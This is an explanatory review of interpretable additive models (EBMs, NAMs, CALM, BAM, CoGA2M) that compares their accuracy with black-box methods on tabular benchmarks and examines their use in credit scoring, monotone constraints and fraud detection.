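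In this model, going from 8 am to 10 am on a working day always lowers the prediction by 353 rentals. In a comparable GA2M, the hour appears in one curve and seven heat maps, and the same change lowers the prediction by between 257 and 430 rentals for the middle 90% of cases. In a study of 25 people, participants answered 54% of questions correctly using CALM's curves and 34% using heat maps, but the researchers did not vary the order of the two formats, so practice may have affected the scores.

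CALM's readers also have to check for what the paper calls hidden jumps. The temperature curve changes between 6 am and 7 am, so moving a case across that boundary also changes the contribution of temperature. A dotted line on the hour's graph marks the boundary. Crossing it adds between 36 and 334 rentals to the prediction that the hour's curve does not show.

On 24 real datasets, CALM was more accurate than an EBM without pairs on 11 and matched it on 13. Compared with an EBM with pairs, it was more accurate on one, equal on 12 and less accurate on 11. CALM added about eight curves to a plain GAM on average, while the EBM added about 15 heat maps. The regions were fairly stable when the model was trained on five different portions of the data, with 71% of features getting the same tree structure every time.

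A curve with two conditions attached can represent an interaction among three features, which a GA2M cannot. On artificial data built around such an interaction, CALM explained 99% of the variance and a GA2M 71%. More levels allow more complicated interactions but soon make the model hard to read. On the bicycle data, CALM with two levels closed 62% of the accuracy gap between a plain GAM and the black box, and with six levels it closed 85%. But a single feature can then have up to 64 curves, each with up to six conditions.

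### Simpler shapes for pairs

Restricting the shape of pair terms can also make them readable. *GAM(L)A* (Flachaire, Hacheme and colleagues, 2022) keeps the usual curves but represents each pair as the product xi·xj with a single coefficient. A selection procedure then removes most of the products, so the reader has a short list of coefficients to check instead of heat maps. However, a product cannot represent an interaction that starts abruptly at a threshold.

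Koike's bivariate additive model, BAM, allows somewhat more flexible shapes. It has no separate curves, and every term is a single hill or valley over two features:

height × e^(−d²/2)

Here d is the distance from the centre, relative to the width of the hill. The width can differ in four directions, and the hill can be rotated. Eight numbers describe each term, so a model with 15 terms has 121 numbers including the constant, plus the list of pairs. Each input to a term starts as a weighted mixture of all the features, and training gradually concentrates the weight on one feature, which determines the pairs. The result depends on the random start, so Koike trains the model ten times and keeps the version that best fits the training data.

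On six datasets, BAM with 15 terms compared with EBMs as follows:

| Dataset and measure | EBM without pairs | BAM | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices (error) | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Bicycle rentals (error) | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| Wine quality (error) | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
| Titanic survival (AUROC) | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Income above a threshold (AUROC) | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
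| Diabetes (AUROC) | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

BAM was much better than the EBM without pairs on the bicycle rental data, where the hour and the type of day interact strongly. It was slightly worse on four datasets, and the difference on the Titanic data is well within the variation between test samples.

A version for the Titanic data has only three terms. For one passenger, these and the constant add up to −0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 = −1.92 log-odds, or a survival chance of about 13%. Almost all of this comes from a valley centred on older passengers in third class. The other two terms are hills, one centred on women in first class and the other on women travelling without siblings or a spouse, so a reader has to combine two graphs to see the effect of being a woman. Koike leaves open whether other sets of hills could produce nearly the same predictions.

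## Accuracy on general tabular benchmarks

Interactions between features matter a lot in some datasets and hardly at all in others, so the accuracy people give up for readable curves varies by dataset. Researchers therefore compare methods on collections of datasets, called benchmarks. In the most careful recent benchmark, EBMs easily beat a standard random forest but are less accurate than the best black-box models on most datasets, usually by a modest amount.

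### The first results for neural additive models

Agarwal and colleagues compared NAMs with five other methods on four datasets. Two of the names in their table are easy to misread. "Credit" is about detecting fraudulent card payments, not about whether borrowers repay, and the "FICO" task is to predict an applicant's credit score, not a default. For house prices and credit scores, the table gives the typical error (root mean squared error):

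| Method | Deaths in intensive care (AUROC) | Card fraud (AUROC) | California house prices (error) | FICO credit score (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Single decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Deep neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

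NAMs and EBMs were about equally accurate on all four benchmarks. The NAM's error was 5% higher than the deep network's when predicting credit scores and 14% higher when predicting house prices. Assuming the dataset's usual units, the house-price errors were about $56,000 for the NAM and $49,000 for the deep network. On that dataset, the NAM achieved about 70% of the deep network's improvement over linear regression.

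Interactions probably explain much of the gap on house prices, because the effect of location depends on latitude and longitude together. The NAM's longitude curve jumps near the longitude of San Francisco, but the model applies the same jump to every district due north or south of the city. In Koike's tests on this dataset, adding feature pairs cut the EBM's error by 16%.

Agarwal and colleagues twice describe their classification scores as areas under the precision-recall curve, a different measure from the AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, and recall is the share of positive cases that the model flags. Random guessing gives a precision-recall area roughly equal to the share of positive cases in the data. According to *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), that share is 0.17% for card fraud and 12.25% for the intensive-care data.

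The scores are almost certainly AUROCs. A precision-recall area of 0.975 would mean that plain logistic regression caught nearly every fraud with hardly any false alarms. An AUROC of 0.975 is much easier to reach, because it allows about 7,100 of the dataset's roughly 284,000 legitimate payments, on average, to look more suspicious than a given fraud. The paper also presents card fraud as a case where NAMs beat EBMs, but the difference was 0.004, and the EBM's score varied by 0.009 between test portions.

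### Is there a trade-off?

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common methods on 20 datasets. They tuned every method, which took 68,500 training runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

This conclusion could mean only that black-box models don't always win, or that choosing a GAM doesn't reduce accuracy on average. *GAM(e) Changer or Not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by the same group, reached the same conclusion, but its detailed results support only the first reading. Black-box models scored best on eight of its 12 datasets, and additive models scored best, sometimes tied, on five.

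Zschech and colleagues call the differences between the best models of each kind marginal, but their largest difference in regression, on hourly bicycle rentals, was substantial. The EBM's error was 0.060, which is 46% higher than XGBoost's 0.041. The size of these figures suggests that they are really squared errors, in which case the EBM's typical error is 21% higher. The EBM also had ten pair terms, so a model with curves alone would probably have done worse.

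The results for all five regression datasets show how counting wins can hide a gap:

| Dataset | Cases | EBM | XGBoost | EBM compared with XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car prices | 205 | 0.083 | 0.097 | 14% lower |
| Student grades | 649 | 0.730 | 0.800 | 9% lower |
| Violent crime | 1,994 | 0.311 | 0.343 | 9% lower |
| Bicycle rentals | 17,379 | 0.060 | 0.041 | 46% higher |
| California house prices | 20,640 | 0.181 | 0.163 | 11% higher |

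The EBM won on three of the five datasets, so its average rank was better (1.4 against 1.6), but its error was on average 5% higher than XGBoost's. Its wins were also uncertain. On car prices, the two methods' errors differed by 0.014, while each method's error varied by more than 0.03 between test portions. On bicycle rentals, the variation was only 0.001, so XGBoost's lead is clear.

The EBM did better on the three small datasets and worse on the two large ones. The largest classification dataset, a survey of 103,904 airline passengers, fits this pattern, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.945 for the EBM and 0.963 for XGBoost. This is expected, because additive models need less data but miss some interactions.

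*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* reviewed 143 papers with results for 430 datasets and found that neither GAMs nor neural networks consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets with more cases and more features, though this advantage was smaller in more recent studies.

Comparing the best model of each kind also favors the additive models, because an analyst has to pick one method. One of the five additive models in the 2022 study, ExNN, uses curves over mixtures of all the features. Zschech and colleagues themselves say its graphs are hard to interpret when there are many features, yet it had the best "interpretable" score on the airline data.

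### Tuning and the choice of datasets

Tuning a method's settings can matter more for accuracy than the choice of method. Zschech and colleagues used default or recommended settings throughout, and the NAM did worse than linear regression on all five regression datasets. On California house prices, its error was about three times that of linear regression, whereas the tuned NAM in the original paper had 23% less error than linear regression on the same data.

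Zschech and colleagues blame overfitting and suspect that the default settings don't suit every dataset. Trying many settings is slow with NAMs, because one training run on the airline data took 3,020 seconds, compared with 31 for the EBM and less than one for XGBoost. An EBM works reasonably well with little tuning, which helps an analyst who expects to retrain the model several times after looking at its curves.

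Agarwal and colleagues ran an automated search for good NAM settings on each dataset but used fixed EBM settings from earlier work. This could have favored NAMs, so their finding that the two were equally accurate might not have held if they had tuned both equally.

The results also depend on the choice of datasets. On Zschech and colleagues' stroke data, every method except the single decision tree, including logistic regression, had an F1 score between 0.927 and 0.930. A benchmark full of datasets like this would show almost no loss of accuracy from using an additive model, and hardly any gain from using curves instead of straight lines.

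Two small datasets tested by Bouchiat and colleagues give quite different pictures. LightGBM in this table is a popular boosted-tree package similar to XGBoost, and the figures are typical errors:

| Method | Fuel economy, 392 cars | Strength of concrete, 1,030 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 3.18 | 10.50 |
| Spline GAM | 2.70 | 5.57 |
| NAM | 2.94 | 6.89 |
| EBM without pairs | 2.98 | 5.15 |
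| EBM with ten pairs | 2.86 | 4.41 |
| LightGBM | 2.96 | 4.94 |

On fuel economy, the older spline GAM had the lowest average error in the table, although the results varied by about 0.2 between test portions. On concrete, the NAM's error was 39% higher than LightGBM's, but the EBM with pairs beat LightGBM.

Researchers disagree about how to choose datasets fairly. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) objects to studies that rely on a few well-known, hand-picked datasets, since their results may not generalise, and uses a broad public collection instead. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, object to large collections that nobody has checked. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, removing many kinds of dataset, including duplicates, artificial data, those with fewer than 500 training cases, and those whose outcome nobody would really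 want to predict.

### Explainable boosting machines on TabArena

TabArena is a public leaderboard that its maintainers update as new methods appear. According to *Position* (2026), it has 30 binary classification tasks, 8 with more than two classes and 13 regression tasks. TabArena's first version included EBMs but no NAMs.

The benchmark by Erickson and colleagues tests EBMs more fairly than most earlier comparisons did. For nearly every method, they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives, and the developers of EBMs supplied the range of EBM settings to search. The strongest entry for each method is usually an ensemble, a weighted average of models with different settings.

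The leaderboard ranks methods by Elo, a rating system best known from chess. Each dataset counts as a match between every pair of methods, and the method with the lower error wins. If a method's rating is d points above its opponent's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means about ten wins for every loss. Erickson and colleagues set a random forest with default settings at 1,000. In the 2025 results, the tuned and ensembled EBM had a rating of 1,292, and the formula gives these chances against it:

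| Method | Elo | Chance of beating the EBM on a dataset |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network | 1,569 | 83% |
| LightGBM | 1,532 | 80% |
| TabPFNv2, a pre-trained transformer | 1,414 | 67% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 16% |

Elo can exaggerate a gap because it ignores the size of each win. A method that always wins by a thousandth would have a very high rating but almost no practical advantage. TabArena therefore also reports "improvability". evaluma's *Distance from the Best*, a guide to ranking software, defines this as the average percentage by which a method's error would have to fall to match the best method on each dataset.

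The EBM's improvability was 14.4%. For yes-or-no tasks, the error is 1 minus the AUROC, so if the best method on a dataset had an AUROC of 0.900, an EBM with exactly this shortfall would have about 0.883. A lender with millions of applicants might care about a difference of 0.017, while a small clinic might accept it to get a model that its doctors can check. Improvability also compares the EBM with whichever method did best on each dataset, which an analyst can't know in advance.

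The ensembled EBM differs slightly from the model that a reader would see as a set of graphs. For quantities such as prices, an average of several EBMs is still a sum of curves and pair terms, because the software can average the curves. For yes-or-no outcomes, averaging the predicted probabilities means that the ensemble is no longer an exact sum on the log-odds scale. A single readable EBM would therefore probably score slightly lower than these figures suggest.

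### Comparison with tabular foundation models

TabPFN, the pre-trained transformer that TabDistill uses to find interactions, is a tabular foundation model, and so is the similar TabICL. Both make predictions for a new table by taking its training cases as part of their input.

Erickson and colleagues found that these foundation models dominated on small datasets, even without tuning. This weakens one of the better arguments for additive models. In the 2022 results, EBMs did best relative to XGBoost on the datasets with fewer than 2,000 cases, where a restricted model has less room to fit noise. A foundation model gets a similar benefit from training on other tables, and it can still use interactions.

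TabPFNv2's rating of 1,414 probably understates its accuracy on such data. The model accepts at most 10,000 training cases and 500 features, so it could not run on some TabArena datasets, and the full leaderboard fills in the missing results.

Foundation models have since taken the first four places among single models on TabArena (version 0.1.4, 2026), according to Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a site that tracks benchmarks. Three are versions of TabPFN and the other is TabICLv2. EBMs were already well behind the leaders in 2025, so the gap has very likely grown.

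Some of this progress may be specific to the benchmarks. *Tabular ML is entering a new benchmark era*, a blog post otherwise enthusiastic about these models, warns that developers could overfit to popular benchmarks and use the results as marketing. A method can move up a leaderboard if its developers keep choosing designs that happen to suit those 51 datasets.

### A spline model with every pair

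Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested their additive model, CoGA2M, on TALENT, a benchmark of 300 datasets. The model uses splines with 4, 16 and 64 knots for each feature, so it can capture both broad trends and fine detail. It ranked 11th of 29 methods on regression and 7th of 32 on both binary and multiclass classification. The paper describes all three results as top-third, although 11th of 29 is slightly outside the top third.

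CoGA2M reached these ranks without tuning. It also treated categories crudely, numbering them and spacing them evenly along a line, as if "married", "single" and "widowed" were points on a scale. It might have ranked higher with better settings.

However, we can learn little from the ranks about models that a person could read, because CoGA2M includes a surface for every pair of features. With 20 features, a reader would have to study 20 curves and 190 heat maps. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that a version with curves alone did worse on all the datasets they tested. They also tried terms with three features, which took far too long to train and did not seem to improve accuracy much. On these data, pairs apparently captured most of what an additive model could gain from interactions.

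The benchmark is less reliable than its size suggests. Erickson and colleagues applied their criteria to the 300 datasets in an earlier benchmark by Ye and colleagues, which uses the TALENT collection, and only 39 passed. Some failed for reasons that don't affect accuracy, such as licensing, but duplicates affect how methods rank. For example, TALENT has separate entries for red wine, white wine and "wine+quality", so a method that suits wine data gets credit several times.

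### Predictions in regions without training data

Most benchmarks divide each dataset at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases. In practice, models are often applied to new kinds of cases, such as a lender's first applicants from a different region. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore compared CoGA2M with LightGBM on data they had deliberately made different from the training data.

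For each dataset, a search algorithm looked for a region inside the data that was hard to predict from the rest. It repeatedly moved the region's boundary, trained a simple model on the cases outside and checked how badly that model predicted the cases inside. The hardest regions became the test data, and both methods trained on the remaining cases.

The team measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the average, and negative for a model that does worse than that. On the 22 datasets in the final comparison, CoGA2M's R² fell by 0.247 less than LightGBM's on average when the test data came from the difficult regions. Resampling the datasets gave a p-value of 0.006, so chance alone would rarely produce such a large average advantage.

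Two datasets supply 62% of the total advantage, one about laptop prices and the other about US Treasury data:

| Datasets included | Average advantage of CoGA2M in R² |
|---|---|
| All 22 | 0.247 |
| Without laptop prices | 0.158 |
| Without laptop prices and Treasury data | 0.103 |

The median advantage was 0.12, about half the mean. CoGA2M lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of the 22 datasets, so the direction of the result is better supported than its size.

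The team should have excluded the laptop price dataset under its own rules. It meant to leave out any dataset on which both methods had an R² of zero or less in the difficult region, since neither had learned anything useful. On laptop prices, CoGA2M had an R² of −0.01 and LightGBM had −2.36.

The same rule removed CoGA2M's worst failures. On two datasets about computer activity, its R² fell to −111 and −232, while LightGBM's fell to about −5.7 and −5.5. An R² of −111 means that the squared error was 112 times that of always predicting the average. With these two datasets included, CoGA2M's average R² would have been 13.6 below LightGBM's instead of 0.247 above it.

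Two datasets can reverse the average, so it is a poor summary, but the failures matter because a spline surface can rise or fall steeply where it has no data to constrain it. LightGBM's predictions seldom go far outside the range of outcomes in the training data, because it builds them from averages over training cases. Dimitriadis and colleagues noticed that some of their own curves and surfaces had pronounced shapes in regions without data. EBMs use lookup tables built from trees, so they are unlikely to fail in this way, but the study did not test them and its favourable results may not apply to them either.

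## Accuracy in credit scoring and default prediction

On credit data, EBMs and NAMs come very close to black-box models in accuracy. It is less clear how much they improve on logistic regression, because the logistic regression in a research paper is usually a plain sum of straight lines, while a lender's own may contain years of manual work on bands and transformations.

### Why lenders need readable models

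A lender that refuses an applicant may have to give reasons. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, report that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had recently confirmed that this duty applies to machine-learning models too. In the EU, data-protection law requires firms to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated credit decisions, according to Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*

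With an additive model, a lender can find the reasons for a decision by sorting the applicant's contributions. For the loan applicant in the first section, the letter would list heavy card use (+0.9) and then a short credit history (+0.4). But the ranking depends on how the model splits contributions between features. If low income adds 0.6 in total but the data includes both monthly and annual income, each might get 0.3, and both would rank below credit history.

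A lender with a black-box model has to rely on post-hoc explanations. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites evidence that small changes to the data or the sampling procedure can materially alter these explanations. The lender could then give two nearly identical applicants different reasons for refusing them.

Banks also have to validate their models. Many regulated banks use their own estimates of default risk to calculate how much capital they must hold, so supervisors want to know how a model arrives at those estimates. Schwartz and colleagues report that in 2023 the European Banking Authority advised banks building such models to avoid using too many features, features that add no significant information, and complex methods where simpler ones give similar results. About 54% of European banks were using AI to assess creditworthiness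 by November 2024, but logistic regression and its close relatives were still the dominant methods for predicting default.

### Accuracy and profit in trade credit

The most direct evidence on how much accuracy a lender gives up by using a readable model comes from a 2023 comparison. It used data from a large trade-credit insurer, which compensates suppliers when their business customers fail to pay. The models predicted whether European companies with assets above €1 million would default within a year. The researchers trained them on 76,089 rows from 2019 and, because defaults are rare, added defaults from the two previous years. They tested on 44,151 rows from 2020, 61,406 from 2021 and 59,074 from 2022.

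One study compared 12 methods on 35 features, mostly items from company accounts. Two of the methods were additive models: an EBM and GAMI-Net, which builds its curves from neural networks. Neither included terms for pairs of features, so a reader of either model would have 35 curves to check and no heat maps.

The researchers also applied the European Central Bank's tests for capital models. One requires at least seven risk grades for borrowers who have not defaulted. The random forest produced only four distinct grades and two other methods produced only five, so all three failed. Another test checks whether more borrowers default than the model predicted. The EBM and XGBoost passed it for every grade in every year, while logistic regression did worse.

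XGBoost had the highest AUROC in all three years, with the EBM close behind. To compare profits, the researchers then simulated a lender that invests €100 in every loan with a good enough grade. The interest on each loan has four parts:

- 3.25% for the risk-free rate
- 0.75% for the lender's funding costs
- 0.50% as a commercial margin
- a risk premium equal to the default risk that the model predicts, up to a cap for each grade

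If the borrower repays, the lender's profit is the margin plus the risk premium. If the borrower defaults, the lender loses 45% of the loan and interest. When the predicted risk is correct, the rule gives these results per €100:

| Default risk | Profit if repaid | Loss if the borrower defaults | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €1.50 | €47.48 | €1.01 |
| 4% | €4.50 | €48.83 | €2.37 |

If the model predicts 1% but the true risk is 3%, the expected profit drops to about €0.03.

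An ordinary neural network earned the most. The best additive model earned 14 to 21 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a year less, depending on the year and on how much risk the lender accepted. On €1 billion of loans, that difference would be €1.4 million to €2.1 million a year, equivalent to about three or four more defaults per 1,000 approved loans. Traditional readable methods such as logistic regression earned about 25 to 30 basis points less than the neural network, so switching from them to an additive model gained roughly 10 basis points.

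The simulated lender earned at least as much with the additive models as with the tree-based black-box models, so readability reduced earnings only in comparison with one neural network. When the lender accepted only the safest borrowers, up to grade 5, it earned the most with GAMI-Net.

### Why the most accurate model was not the most profitable

The researchers found no evidence that models with a higher AUROC also earned more. The neural network earned the most with one of the lowest AUROCs, while LightGBM earned little despite a good AUROC. The researchers left the reasons for this to later work.

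The lending rule may be part of the reason. The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks borrowers, but the predicted risk also sets the interest rate. Suppose two models rank everyone identically, but one predicts a 2% risk for a borrower and the other 1%. With the first model, the lender charges €1 more per €100, and the simulated borrower always accepts, whereas a real one might go to a cheaper lender. The cap on the risk premium limits the first model's advantage but doesn't remove it.

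The AUROC also counts every pair of borrowers equally. Improving the order of two borrowers whom the lender would refuse anyway raises the AUROC without affecting profit. Mistakes near the cut-off matter much more because they determine who gets a loan.

The expected profit in the table is higher at a 4% default risk than at 1%, because the premium covers the full default risk while the lender loses only 45% of the money when a borrower defaults. Approving riskier borrowers therefore raises a model's expected profit under this rule, as long as the model prices their loans correctly. Different prices or recovery rates could change the ranking of models.

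The figure of 14 to 21 basis points also compares the additive models with the black box that turned out best on the test data. A lender that chose its black box by AUROC would have picked XGBoost and would have lost nothing by using an additive model instead.

### Lending Club loans

Schwartz and colleagues tested EBMs on consumer loans from Lending Club, a US platform where individuals lent to each other. They trained on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested on loans issued from August 2015 to December 2018. About 20% of the borrowers defaulted. With all 87 features, the results were:

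| Model | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.6653 | 0.3389 |
| XGBoost | 0.6687 | 0.3436 |
| EBM | 0.6744 | 0.3518 |

The EBM scored best on both measures, but all three models were weak, since an AUROC of about two thirds is not far above guessing. The team did not tune the models extensively, and XGBoost usually needs more tuning than an EBM, so its poor result here is not good evidence that EBMs are more accurate on such loans.

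The team's main aim was to make the model smaller. They ranked the features by their importance in the XGBoost model and retrained the EBM on only the top few. Adding more than ten features did not improve the EBM substantially. With 20 features, it had an AUROC of 0.6720, still higher than that of XGBoost with all 87.

A short list of features is easier to check. The ten most important features in all three models included the borrower's credit score, income and loan amount, but also whether the borrower lived in New York and whether the length of employment was missing. A lender would find it hard to justify refusing a loan for either of the last two reasons.

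Adding terms for pairs of features barely improved performance. With nine pair terms, the most tested, the F1 score rose by 0.4%, the biggest gain on any measure. The team suggests that lenders can sometimes leave out interactions between features altogether.

Another reason they give is that one heat map looked wrong, because it seemed to show that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans. The single-feature curves showed risk rising with loan size and falling with income, as expected. But a heat map only corrects the curves, so high earners with small loans could still be among the safest borrowers once a lender adds the heat map to both curves.

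### How good is the logistic regression?

On two widely used datasets, Chen and Ye found a larger advantage over logistic regression. One covers 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, and the other is Give Me Some Credit, a competition dataset from which they used about 121,000 borrowers. The monotone NAM in this table has constraints on its curves, described below:

| Model | Taiwan cards (AUROC) | Give Me Some Credit (AUROC) |
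|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.736 | 0.779 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.789 | 0.800 |
| NAM | 0.789 | 0.800 |
| Monotone NAM | 0.792 | 0.800 |

On both datasets, the NAM was as accurate as the ordinary neural network, so restricting the model to single-feature curves did not reduce accuracy. Chen and Ye left out age to avoid discrimination, which lowered the ordinary network's AUROC on Give Me Some Credit from 0.811 to 0.800. All their networks had only two hidden units each, which Chen and Ye report was enough, but a larger network might have found interactions that these missed.

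The logistic regression in this table had no interactions and no hand-made bands for its features. A lender's own model can be much harder to improve on. Kok (2024), in *Stakeholder-centric approach to applying machine learning to probability of default models*, tested an EBM and GAMI-Net at a financial institution, and neither predicted better than the logistic regression the institution already used. An additive model that only matches a lender's existing model could still save staff time, because it finds the shapes of the curves automatically.

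### A stress test for credit cards

Zhao, Zhou and Wan (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning for default risk prediction in stress testing*, also compared an EBM with a carefully built logistic regression. They used a real credit card portfolio to predict defaults under possible future economic conditions. Satchell (2026), in *Editor's Letter*, explains that their EBM serves as a benchmark, a second model that validators use to challenge the first.

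The team used discrete-time survival analysis, which predicts when an account will default as well as whether it will. The data contain one row per account per period, such as a month, until the account defaults or the records end. Each row shows whether the account defaulted in that period. A model for yes-or-no outcomes can then predict the risk for each period, and the bank combines these to get the risk over a longer time. For example, an account with a 0.5% risk of default every month has a 0.995¹², or 94.2%, chance of surviving a year and a 5.8% risk of defaulting.

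The features in each row can include the unemployment rate at the time. To run a stress test, the bank replaces the actual rates with those of an imagined recession and adds up the predicted losses.

The EBM, trained on a sample one fifth the size, was about as accurate as the logistic regression and did not need the long manual work on features. The logistic regression might also lose little accuracy on a fifth of the sample, because it has few coefficients to estimate, so this result does not by itself show that EBMs need less data.

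Stress tests are difficult for an EBM because its curves are flat beyond the range of the training data. Zhao and colleagues report that addressing this limitation made their model respond more strongly to economic conditions.

If a bank extends a curve as a straight line beyond the range of its past data, it assumes a slope that those data cannot test. In an additive model, the assumption is at least visible on the graph, and a validator can see how much of the predicted loss depends on it.

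### Monotone constraints

Lenders often want certain curves to go in only one direction, a rule called a monotone constraint. For example, more missed payments should never lower the predicted risk, and a higher income should never raise it.

These constraints also make reasons for refusal more sensible. A practitioner gave an example in *Monotone models*, a GitHub discussion that Garve opened to ask for constraints in the EBM software. If the curve for total debt is U-shaped, a lender could end up refusing some people because their debt is too high and others because it is too low.

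The simplest method, isotonic regression, leaves training unchanged and corrects the finished curve. When neighbouring bins are in the wrong order, it replaces their values with their average, weighted by the number of borrowers in each bin. Suppose the contributions for zero, one, two and three missed payments are 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. The second and third values are in the wrong order, so both become 0.3 if equal numbers of borrowers have one and two missed payments, or 0.35 if three times as many have one. The algorithm repeats this until no value is lower than the one before it.

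Making an EBM's curve rise or fall throughout takes almost no time, because the model already stores one value per bin. InterpretML's *Interpretable Classification* shows how to do this for an age curve with one line of code. In the trade-credit comparison, the researchers forced 10 of the 35 curves to follow expert judgement. One was the curve for retained earnings, the profits a company has kept, where a higher value should mean a lower risk. The changes did not reduce the AUROC or the simulated profit.

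Several users in the GitHub discussion objected to correcting curves after training, because the rest of the model can't adjust. If smoothing raises the predicted risk for people with two missed payments, no other curve changes to compensate.

The software can also block any cut during training that would break the rule. The other curves then adjust to the constraint, which may improve accuracy but can also undo the constraint's effect. Suppose a table contains both monthly and annual income, and risk rises slightly among the highest earners in the data. If the lender constrains only monthly income, the annual-income curve can learn the rise instead. The monthly-income graph will look correct, but the model will still predict higher risk for the highest earners.

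For this reason, the EBM developers almost always recommend smoothing after training, except when the analyst is certain that the true effect only rises or only falls, as in some physical systems. In the same discussion, one of them agreed that constraints during training are best if every feature needs one, because the model then has no unconstrained feature that could offset them.

**Penalties in neural models.** Chen and Ye constrain NAMs by adding a penalty for every place where a curve slopes the wrong way. For a curve f that should rise, training minimises

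prediction error + λ × Σ max(0, −f′(x))²

where f′(x) is the slope at x and the sum runs over evenly spaced values of the feature. A rising curve adds nothing to the sum. If any part of the curve falls, the algorithm increases λ and trains again. In an ordinary neural network, the slope for one feature depends on all the others, so checking every combination is a hard problem. A NAM needs only one check along each curve, and training takes about as long as without constraints.

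The same method can constrain one curve relative to another. In the Give Me Some Credit dataset, one feature counts payments that were 30 to 59 days late and another counts those 60 to 89 days late. The unconstrained NAM penalised the shorter delay more heavily, so a borrower who was already 30 days late could have improved their score by waiting another month to pay. Chen and Ye added a second penalty requiring the curve for the longer delay to rise at least as steeply as the curve for the shorter one, and the AUROC did not change.

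### Constraints and pairs of features

A model with heat maps can be non-monotone in a feature even if that feature's curve is monotone. Suppose a and b range from −1 to 1 and the model predicts 0.5a + ab. The curve for a, 0.5a, always rises, but increasing a lowers the prediction when b is below −0.5.

Hu, Aramideh and colleagues (2023), in *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost*, constrain the whole model instead of the separate curves. They choose feature pairs with a method such as FAST, then train XGBoost so that each tree branch uses only one feature or one of the chosen pairs, and predictions move only in the required direction. They then sort the leaves of all the trees into curves and heat maps, and purify the heat maps by moving any single-feature effects into the curves.

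This method was compared with an EBM on artificial data in which every true effect was monotone. For yes-or-no outcomes, the AUROCs were 0.670 and 0.668 on data without interactions, and 0.725 for both methods on data with them. The constraints did not lower the AUROC here, but they could not conflict with the true pattern in these data.

The graphs of such a model can appear to break the rule even when its predictions follow it. For example, if the prediction is a + b + ab over the same range, it never falls as a rises, but the heat map for ab slopes down wherever b is negative. If the features are correlated, even a single-feature curve can fall in places. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the curves of a monotone model should be monotone too. A bank that shows its graphs to a supervisor would have to explain why a curve falls even though predicted risk never falls as that feature rises.

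### What constraints cost on real credit data

Koklev measured the cost of monotone constraints on five public datasets. The study used boosted trees that can combine any features, so the figures apply only indirectly to additive models. Koklev trained each model with and without constraints, using the same search for good settings, and averaged the results over XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, another boosting package. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a rise means worse predictions:

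| Dataset | Training cases | Features constrained | Fall in AUROC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

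The constraints barely reduced accuracy on the two large datasets. A 2.4% fall, like the one for the Polish companies, would lower an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.78. The effect on predicted probabilities was more serious in the Polish data, and a bank that uses those probabilities to set interest rates or capital would care about that more than the ranking.

Koklev attributes large losses in accuracy to small datasets with many constraints. Five datasets are too few to separate the effect of dataset size from that of the number of constraints, and the 300 test cases in the German data were too few to measure a small effect. Some of the Polish constraints may also have been wrong. A rising accounting ratio can be a good sign up to a point and a warning beyond it, and a monotonic constraint would hide that reversal.

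### Card fraud

Fraud detection is a different problem, because positive cases are so rare. The dataset that Agarwal and colleagues used for their NAM contains 492 frauds among 284,807 card payments. Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli (2026), in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine*, tuned several models on the same data and then retrained them on 18 features:

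| Model | AUROC | Share of alarms that were frauds | Share of frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.983 | 91.7% | 76.3% |
| Logistic regression | 0.979 | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| XGBoost | 0.977 | 80.6% | 82.2% |
| Random forest | 0.976 | 94.2% | 76.1% |
| Single decision tree | 0.924 | 69.9% | 81.0% |

The EBM had the highest AUROC, but it had an advantage because the 18 features were those most important in the EBM. In the earlier tuning step, it scored 0.984 and logistic regression scored 0.981. Both scores are so close to 1 that the choice of model has little effect on the ranking.

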